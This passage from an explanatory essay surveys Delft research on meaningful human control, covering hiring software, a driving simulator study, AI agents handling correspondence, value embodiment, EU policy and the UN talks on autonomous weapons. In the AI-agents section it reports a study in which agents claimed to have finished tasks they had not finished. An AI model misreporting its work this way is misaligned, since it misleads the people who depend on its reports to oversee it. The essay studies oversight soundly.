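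The first property is a moral operational design domain. Car makers already specify the conditions in which an automated system can work, such as certain roads or weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral limit, so the domain includes only situations in which the system is both able and morally permitted to operate. The employer would have to weigh its interest in reducing discrimination against the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves. It might then rule out scoring faces, or send applicants whose disability affects their speech to a human interviewer. The software would also need a mechanism to keep it within these limits.

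The paper explicitly allows an employer to conclude that AI has no acceptable use here. This raises the question of whether to build the system at all, which the values hierarchy does not address.

The second property is that people and software have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. In a car, it would be dangerous if the driver believed the automation was in control while the automation treated the driver as in control. In hiring, the employer and the software need compatible representations of competence. The employer may think of teamwork as a willingness to disagree openly, while the software has learned which expressions and voices went with good reviews. If past managers preferred confident talkers, the software will probably rate them higher too, and the employer could end up with a less diverse staff.

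For the third property, the paper uses a principle from Frank Flemisch and colleagues about the balance between people and machines:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A hiring manager has the authority to set the pass mark and choose whom to hire. But if she only signs off on the software's list, she lacks the ability to use that authority well, and blaming her for a discriminatory list would make her a scapegoat. She would need to see the interviews and the basis for the scores while she could still change the outcome.

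The principle only sets upper limits, so an employer could satisfy it by making nobody responsible for anything. The fourth property prevents this by requiring explicit links between the system's actions and people who are aware of their moral responsibility. When the manager sets the pass mark, she should realise that she is deciding whom to reject, even though software carries out the decision. After any rejection, an investigator should be able to find out who set the pass mark and who chose the performance reviews as training data. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest documenting such choices with values hierarchies. They acknowledge that this property may be stricter than the 2018 tracing condition.

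In their view, a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, and even having all four may not be enough. The hiring system seems to fail, since nobody has stated its moral limits or can explain its scores. But they do not say how much of each property is enough. Unlike a hen's floor space, which an inspector can measure, a manager's understanding of a score has no comparable figure.

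### Calvert's framework

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025), Simeon Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, offers a procedure for autonomous systems of any kind. Calvert derived nine principles from a review of work on weapons, cars and healthcare. Some restate earlier ideas, including tracking, tracing and the distinction between proximal and distal influence. Others are that designers should involve a broad range of stakeholders and use the framework to evaluate systems as well as design them.

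Calvert usefully adds an account of change over time. A system that people control well at launch may later change, and so may its users. Calvert distinguishes "proximal updating", in which the user or the software learns from experience, from "distal updating", in which someone outside decides to change the software, retrain the users or alter the rules. Calvert also adds redundancy, which the theory had not required. For instance, a remote supervisor could step in when a driver and car are together about to lose control.

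To apply the framework, a team maps everyone who can influence the system, from the user through designers and trainers to regulators and society. It then works out how each of them can control the system or correct it later. For the hiring software, the map would include the vendor and the authorities that enforce employment law. This analysis helps with tracing because it shows where knowledge and responsibility should lie. It helps less with tracking, which Calvert finds harder to capture. The framework indicates whose reasons might matter, but Calvert does not cover the technical design of software that responds to those reasons.

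### Felt control and actual control

Earlier evaluations of control over automated cars relied on crash analyses or interviews with Tesla users. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, instead derived questions from the four properties and put them to 24 people in a driving simulator. The drivers were aged 23 to 36 and came from Delft's student and research community.

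Each driver wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. On each run they drove about 1.4 km of rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower vehicles with traffic coming the other way. They could steer but not brake or accelerate. On every automated run, the system failed once without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected him. The car would hit him unless the driver intervened. George and colleagues had told the drivers that the system might make such mistakes and that they would need to step in.

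The study compared two ways for a driver and an automated system to share the steering. In haptic shared control, both apply force to the wheel at the same time. In traded control, the automation stops steering when the driver pushes hard enough, and gradually takes over again after the driver has eased off for more than a second. Each participant drove once manually and then four times in each mode, in random order. After each automated run, they rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including whether they had enough control and whether the car understood their intentions.

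George and colleagues predicted eight differences in behaviour between the modes, and the data confirmed four. With shared control, drivers reacted faster to the failure (by 1.33 standard deviations) and took over more often (1.37). Their maximum steering force was lower (0.57), and their closest approach to the motorcyclist, measured as time to collision, was less critical (0.35). The modes did not differ significantly in steering conflict (how much driver and automation push against each other), how often drivers reversed the steering, how smooth the path was, or how far the car strayed from the automation's planned path.

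Part of the apparent advantage of shared control may come from how the study measured takeovers and reaction times, where the two modes differed most. The study recorded a takeover in traded control when the automation stopped steering, but in shared control when driver and automation only began to push against each other. It used the same two signals to time reactions.

The links between behaviour and feelings were weaker. The data confirmed only one of 15 predictions, that drivers would feel less understood by the car when there was more steering conflict (β = −0.34, where β is the slope of the fitted relationship). Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure felt more in control (β = 0.24), which was also statistically significant but went against the prediction. The other 13 links were not significant, perhaps because the sample was small. A standard correction for 15 tests would require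 a p-value below about 0.003, which the steering conflict result meets (p = 0.001) but the reaction time result does not (p = 0.014).

Complacency may explain the surprise, since people who feel in control may relax and react late. George and colleagues doubt this because drivers felt more in control with shared control but reacted faster. However, their statistical model accounts for the difference between the modes, so complacency could still explain the pattern within each mode. They also suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may make the driver feel more in charge.

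Whichever explanation is right, feeling in control is not good evidence of being in control. In this task, a slow reaction left less time to save the motorcyclist. Less resistance from the wheel was associated with a stronger feeling that the car tracked the driver's intentions, but the car followed a fixed path and never adapted to anyone.

The study left much of meaningful human control unmeasured. It had no questions about the first property, because both modes had the same moral operational design domain. For the second, it did not check whether the drivers' picture of the situation matched the automation's. For the third, it measured whether drivers felt in control, but not their workload or awareness of the situation. For the fourth, it measured whether they felt responsible, not whether anyone could trace a crash back to the right person. Drivers gave high ratings for responsibility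 in both modes, accepting more than their authority over the car justified, since they had no brakes.

George and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could use such experiments as evidence when seeking approval for a vehicle. Relying mainly on drivers' ratings would be risky, since a company could improve them by making the steering feel gentler. Regulators would also need to know whether drivers can prevent the crashes they would be blamed for.

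### From cars to AI agents

In September 2026 Baum and colleagues, who work in Germany and Oxford rather than at Delft, extended the account to AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. They imagine the head of a research group who gives an agent control of her correspondence. The agent handles dozens of items an hour, so she would gain nothing from using it if she had to approve each one.

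Suppose the agent declines meetings on her behalf. Each refusal is reasonable, perhaps because someone else has already taken the slot. Over a week, though, most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The agent has followed her proximal reasons but failed to track her distal commitment to supervising students.

Baum and colleagues propose that the supervisor write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she looks for patterns in what the agent did and revises the agenda. In response to Veluwenkamp's worry that moral reasons may belong to everyone equally, they argue that the agent tracks reasons that apply to her as the supervisor of these students.

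The tracking condition applies well here, and may even be easier to test than in a weapon. A tester could give the agent the same inbox twice, once with an instruction to prioritize students and once without, and see whether its refusals change. No set of tests covers every situation, but this one checks the kind of conditional Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had in mind.

Tracing is harder. Baum and colleagues rely on "strict moral answerability", under which the group leader must answer for any harm her role required her to guard against, even if she was not at fault and could not have foreseen it. She is answerable because she could have taken precautions earlier. Answering means giving reasons, and she deserves blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. If the agent ignored a sound agenda, its provider must answer too.

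This ensures that somebody owes an explanation, but the 2018 condition also required that person to be able to understand what the system can do. Without that understanding, the group leader could not give the explanation she owes. Baum and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring that people be able to express the agenda as reasons, check the agent's conduct against it and make revisions that take effect. Current agents do not appear to meet these requirements. In one study they cite, agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished, which would mislead anyone who relied on those reports. Baum and colleagues conclude that high-risk uses should wait.

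That conclusion is right if tracing is to remain as strong a requirement as it was originally. Their account also covers only cases with a single person in charge. It does not yet specify who is answerable when several people share the supervision, or when agents acting for different people negotiate with one another. The problem of many hands returns in those cases.

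## Values in AI systems and influence on public policy, 2018 to 2026

In the late 2010s, companies and public bodies began to publish ethical principles for AI. In 2019, for example, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI listed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Meaningful human control concerns the people accountable for a system. A principle such as fairness also applies to the system itself, so somebody has to be able to check whether the system meets it. Delft philosophers tried to explain what to look for in such a check, and several of them sat on committees that advised governments.

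### When a system embodies a value

In 2020 Ibo van de Poel distinguished the values that designers intend, the values that a system embodies and the values that its use realises. What designers intend does not reliably show what a system embodies, because they can aim at safety and build something dangerous. The results of using a system can also mislead. One fatal crash does not show that a self-driving car is unsafe, since somebody may have misused it or the circumstances may have been exceptional. Results also come too late for an assessor who wants to know whether the car is safe before it is on the road.

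An embodied value has to lie in the design. On van de Poel's account, which extends one he wrote with Peter Kroes in 2014, a technical artefact embodies a value if:

- its designers designed it for that value, and
- using it properly contributes to the value because they did so.

A sea dike embodies safety because engineers build dikes to stop floods, and they do. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, even if its makers intended it to. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that.

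A recommender system that is meant to serve customers but regularly creates "filter bubbles", in which people see mostly what they already agree with, is a harder case for the account. Under the account, the system does not embody disrespect or untruth, because nobody intended this effect. Van de Poel concedes that this may seem wrong. He replies that once a harm recurs, the designers have a duty to redesign the system, and that until they do, it fails to embody the opposite, positive values. He keeps intentions in the account because without them the bread knife would embody killing.

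That last step is unconvincing. The account already covers only proper use, and stabbing someone is not a proper use of a bread knife. But filter bubbles arise when people use the recommender as its makers intend. Van de Poel could therefore say that an artefact embodies the harms its proper use regularly causes, and the knife would not be a counterexample.

### People and rules as parts of the system

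Van de Poel applies the account to whole AI systems, which he regards as sociotechnical, meaning that they work only through a combination of technology, people and institutions. He uses "institutions" to mean rules that people follow, such as the Dutch rule that drivers keep to the right or pay a fine. AI systems also include artificial agents, which act and adapt without step-by-step direction, and "technical norms", the coded rules that govern how those agents interact.

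He counts people as parts because they do things that software cannot. People have values and can deliberately build them into other things. An artificial agent can embody values but cannot embed them in anything else, because it has no intentions. Human operators can also judge the results by their own values and improvise when something unexpected happens. This makes them a risk to the designers' plan, but they sometimes save it. Institutions matter because they regulate how people deal with each other and with the technology.

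Hardly anyone designs the whole of a large system, so Van de Poel says that a system embodies a value if it contributes to that value because of the components that people designed for it. Suppose a city uses a program to select benefit claims for fraud checks, and the program selects too many immigrants. The city could leave the program unchanged and add a rule that no family loses money until a caseworker has reviewed the file without seeing the program's score. If the rule makes the decisions fair, the system embodies fairness even though the program doesn't.

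A system that learns can also lose a value by adapting until it no longer serves its designers' purpose. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, call this "disembodying" and argue that value sensitive design needs changes to address it, including monitoring and redesign throughout a system's life. Van de Poel also suggests preventing the system from altering some technical norms. He sees a paradox in AI systems needing less human intervention to run but continual human oversight to keep the right values. He refers here to the 2018 account of meaningful human control, and returns to the problem of control in a later chapter, *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*.

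*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) agrees with van de Poel that AI can carry moral values, but puts more weight on AI's ability to make decisions. It supports the claim with simulations in which artificial agents can behave morally or immorally. Such tests can show that a design choice changes an agent's behaviour, but not whether the people and rules around the agent would preserve the effect.

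Van de Poel assesses a system on the assumption that everyone follows the relevant rules. If the city's caseworkers are so busy that they approve every file without reading it, his account implies that the system still embodies fairness but fails to realise it. A regulator who looked only at embodied values could therefore approve a system that has good rules but isn't fair in practice.

### Starting from human rights

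Van de Poel's theory explains how to tell whether a system embodies a given value, but leaves open which values designers should choose. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, take their values from the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. They put human dignity at the top of the values hierarchy. Freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life come below it, followed by non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and safety, which are more familiar from AI ethics. Stakeholders do not choose the values, but then work out what each one requires in a particular setting through interviews, imagined scenarios and prototypes.

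Aizenberg and van den Hoven make dignity less vague by describing three ways to violate it, taken from the philosopher Moshe Halbertal. These are treating people as exchangeable, rejecting what they have to contribute, and humiliating them, for instance by taking away their control over how others represent them. If software scores employees' performance and they cannot contest the score, anyone who wants a high score has to behave like the software's model of a good employee. A designer working from preferences might leave this alone if a survey found that most of the staff were content with it, but one working from the Charter would still owe each employee an understandable justification for the score and a way to challenge it.

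The approach also gives designers a reason to ask what a human activity is for before they automate it. For example, an algorithm that plans university students' courses could match courses to grades and specialisations, but a human adviser also draws out interests that a student would not have mentioned and offers support in anxious moments. The university might therefore decide to automate only part of the job. Aizenberg and van den Hoven say designers should reject AI for a given purpose if no version of the technology respects an important right, just as a car or a bridge has to meet safety standards before anyone may use it.

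Using the Charter partly answers Noëmi Manders-Huits's complaint that value sensitive design does not say whose values should count. Racist preferences, for example, conflict with the Charter's ban on discrimination. But the Charter's authority here comes from agreement. Aizenberg and van den Hoven choose it as the most widely shared and institutionalised set of values among EU members, and accept that other societies may choose differently. For a public body, the Charter is a better starting point than a focus group, but it is not a moral theory. It also does not cover the hens in van de Poel's example, because its highest value is human dignity.

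Most of the hard decisions come when the rights are translated into design requirements. Aizenberg and van den Hoven treat the rights as moral values and set aside how courts interpret them, so that designers can go beyond the law. However, stakeholders could also agree on an interpretation of privacy that a court would reject. The paper leaves open who selects the stakeholders, how to tell whether they agree, and whether an outside body should certify the process.

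### Values that change after deployment

Even a well-chosen set of values may become outdated while a technology is still in use. Van de Poel's ValueChange project, which the European Research Council began funding in 2018, studied how new values emerge, how priorities among values shift and how people reinterpret existing ones. For example, promoters of smart electricity meters thought mainly about energy, but in 2009 the Dutch Senate refused to make the meters compulsory, largely because of privacy. One response is to make technology adaptable, for instance by designing a meter that can later be set to send readings less often.

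Designers can look for such changes in text. Tristan de Wildt, van de Poel and Emile Chappin used topic models, which group documents by the words that tend to occur together, to trace values in large collections of writing on energy technologies. A topic model can detect a discussion of safety that never uses the word. Enrico Liscio and colleagues, working in the national research programme on hybrid intelligence, developed Axies, a method in which software selects comments from members of the public, and people read them and name the values behind them. Both methods identify values that people express, but they do not assess whether those values are justified, and they may miss the values of people who seldom write.

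### Dissent from inside Delft

Roel Dobbe, who works in Delft's Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management, approaches the subject from system safety, an engineering field associated with Nancy Leveson of MIT. Leveson holds that safety is a property of the whole system and that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost this way in 1999, when its sensors registered the jolt of its legs unfolding and its software treated the signal as a touchdown, shutting off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

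In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dobbe argues that AI developers should learn from the system safety tradition, because making a model more accurate or reliable does not by itself make its use safe. Developers should start with the harms they want to prevent, then work out what constraints would prevent them and who, from the operator to the regulator, will enforce those constraints.

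Van de Poel also includes people and institutions, so his account has much in common with system safety. But system safety attributes departures from the rules to working conditions. An investigator using this approach who found caseworkers approving files unread would ask about their caseload and targets before blaming them. This also raises a problem for the tracing condition, because a caseworker could satisfy it and still have no power over the staffing decisions that make careful review impossible.

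Seda Gürses, a computer scientist in the same faculty, has a more radical objection. In *POTs: Protective Optimization Technologies* (2020), Gürses, Bogdan Kulynych, Rebekah Overdorf and Carmela Troncoso argue that systems built to optimise something often harm people who don't use them. A navigation app such as Waze may serve drivers well by sending them through a quiet residential area, but this brings noise and danger to residents who may never have opened the app. Making the app fairer to its users would not help those residents, and the company may have little reason to help them.

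Gürses and colleagues therefore propose tools that outsiders can use against such a system without its owner's cooperation. In one case study, they calculate how the town of Leonia, New Jersey, could slow traffic on some of its roads so that the app would stop routing commuters through the town.

Value sensitive design already gives designers a duty to consider the residents as indirect stakeholders, which a defender could offer as an answer to the objection. But the company decides whether to consult them and whether to accept a worse product for their sake, so the objection is strong wherever the harm is profitable. The remedy of slowing the roads in one town may also send the traffic to the next one, whose residents may not have a computer scientist to help them. Public rules could protect both towns.

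### European policy

In March 2018, shortly after the paper by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven appeared, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies published a statement on AI. The group is an independent body that advises the European Commission, and van den Hoven was a member at the time. The statement invokes meaningful human control and proposes nine principles drawn from European treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, beginning with human dignity.

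His membership gave Delft a direct route into European policy advice. But a committee wrote the statement, which uses the general idea of meaningful human control without the tracking and tracing conditions. Aizenberg and van den Hoven later presented their human rights method as a way to do the kind of design that the statement and the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines had called for. The expert group also had members with Delft connections, including Aimee van Wynsberghe, then at Delft, and Virginia Dignum, who had moved from Delft to Umeå University in Sweden.

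Delft's influence on the EU's AI Act of 2024 is harder to establish. The Act requires "human oversight" of high-risk systems by people who can understand a system's limits and stop it. This resembles part of the tracing condition, but many people had called for human oversight, and the similarity is too general to show where the requirement came from.

The evidence is better for *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a report that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2020. Santoni de Sio was its rapporteur while working on the Delft driving research. The report makes 20 recommendations on safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. On responsibility, besides compensation after a crash, it recommends that the people who make, regulate and use the vehicles have clear obligations and take them seriously, that somebody have a duty to explain what a vehicle did,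 and that there be a fair way to decide who is to blame.

These recommendations correspond closely to the four responsibility gaps that Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci described the following year. The classification is unusual enough, and the rapporteur's role clear enough, for this to count as real use of the Delft work. But the recommendations were not binding, and their inclusion does not show that any manufacturer changed a car because of them.

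### Weapons and the UN talks

Ilse Verdiesen, an officer in the Dutch armed forces who did doctoral research at Delft, wrote *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) with Santoni de Sio and Dignum. They define accountability as an obligation to explain one's conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament. Their framework, meant for the organisations that would use such weapons, covers control at three levels (the technology, the people working with it and the institutions that govern them) before, during and after a weapon's deployment.

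The grid helps reveal missing connections. For example, a weapon might keep a perfect log of an attack, but no inquiry has the power to obtain it. The technical means of accountability then exist, but nobody has to explain the attack. The framework thus adds the political institutions that the 2018 argument about weapons had mostly left in the background.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that usually operates by consensus. The expert group's draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint, and did not use the phrase "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the two phrases as interchangeable and considers the substance more important than the term. The campaign group Stop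 Killer Robots kept the older phrase, arguing in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability depends on meaningful human control and that users' understanding of a weapon is a key component of such control.

The demand that soldiers understand their weapons is close to the Delft account, but it is weak evidence of Delft's influence. The phrase "meaningful human control" originated in the weapons debate, and people could make this demand without drawing on philosophy.

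On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. It still states that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising it, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays reports by the *Washington Post* and Human Rights Watch. They removed requirements that weapons be predictable and reliable, and that people review AI-chosen targets before an attack. The final version also no longer refers to explainability, traceability, or the design and development of weapons.

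Under the 2018 account, losing human review of each target matters less than losing reliability, because an unreliable weapon cannot meet the tracking condition. A text that leaves out design also leaves out some of the people who could make control possible. Traceability in the UN drafts is narrower than the tracing condition because it mainly helps investigators after an attack, but without it they would find it harder to identify the person responsible.

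States also disagree about the legal effect of the wording that remains in the text. In a UN transcript, Turkey says that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. The Delft philosophers could accept the point about constant control, but if the references create no new standards, the text adds little to existing law.

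The treaty's review conference in November was supposed to decide the next steps. On 18 November the International Committee of the Red Cross warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states had to act to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". At 3:30 on the last night, "elaborate" replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed.

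The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but left its legal status open. Løvold criticizes the outcome, but *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) likewise reports that the diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules. As of early December 2026, the talks have therefore produced neither a treaty nor a mandate to negotiate one, and any single state can block further progress there.

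### Health

Delft has a more formal position in health policy. On 6 March 2025, its Digital Ethics Centre became a World Health Organization collaborating centre on the ethics and governance of AI in healthcare. According to 4TU.Federation's *TU Delft becomes WHO Collaborating Centre on AI healthcare governance* (2025), its task is to advise the WHO on ethics, laws and regulations. Van den Hoven runs the centre with Stefan Buijsman, its managing director. Delft Digital Ethics Centre's *WHO Designation Ceremony* (2025) describes a joint centre that Buijsman leads with colleagues from Erasmus University and its medical centre in Rotterdam, which links the Delft group to a hospital.

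The designation shows that the WHO wants the centre's advice, but not which advice the WHO has followed or whether patients are better off. Delft researchers also have no single position for the centre to pass on, and their differences would affect which software a hospital buys. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci regard a doctor's inability to explain an opaque program's advice as a gap in responsibility, while the Delft philosopher Juan Manuel Durán argues that doctors can be justified in trusting such a program if it is reliable enough.
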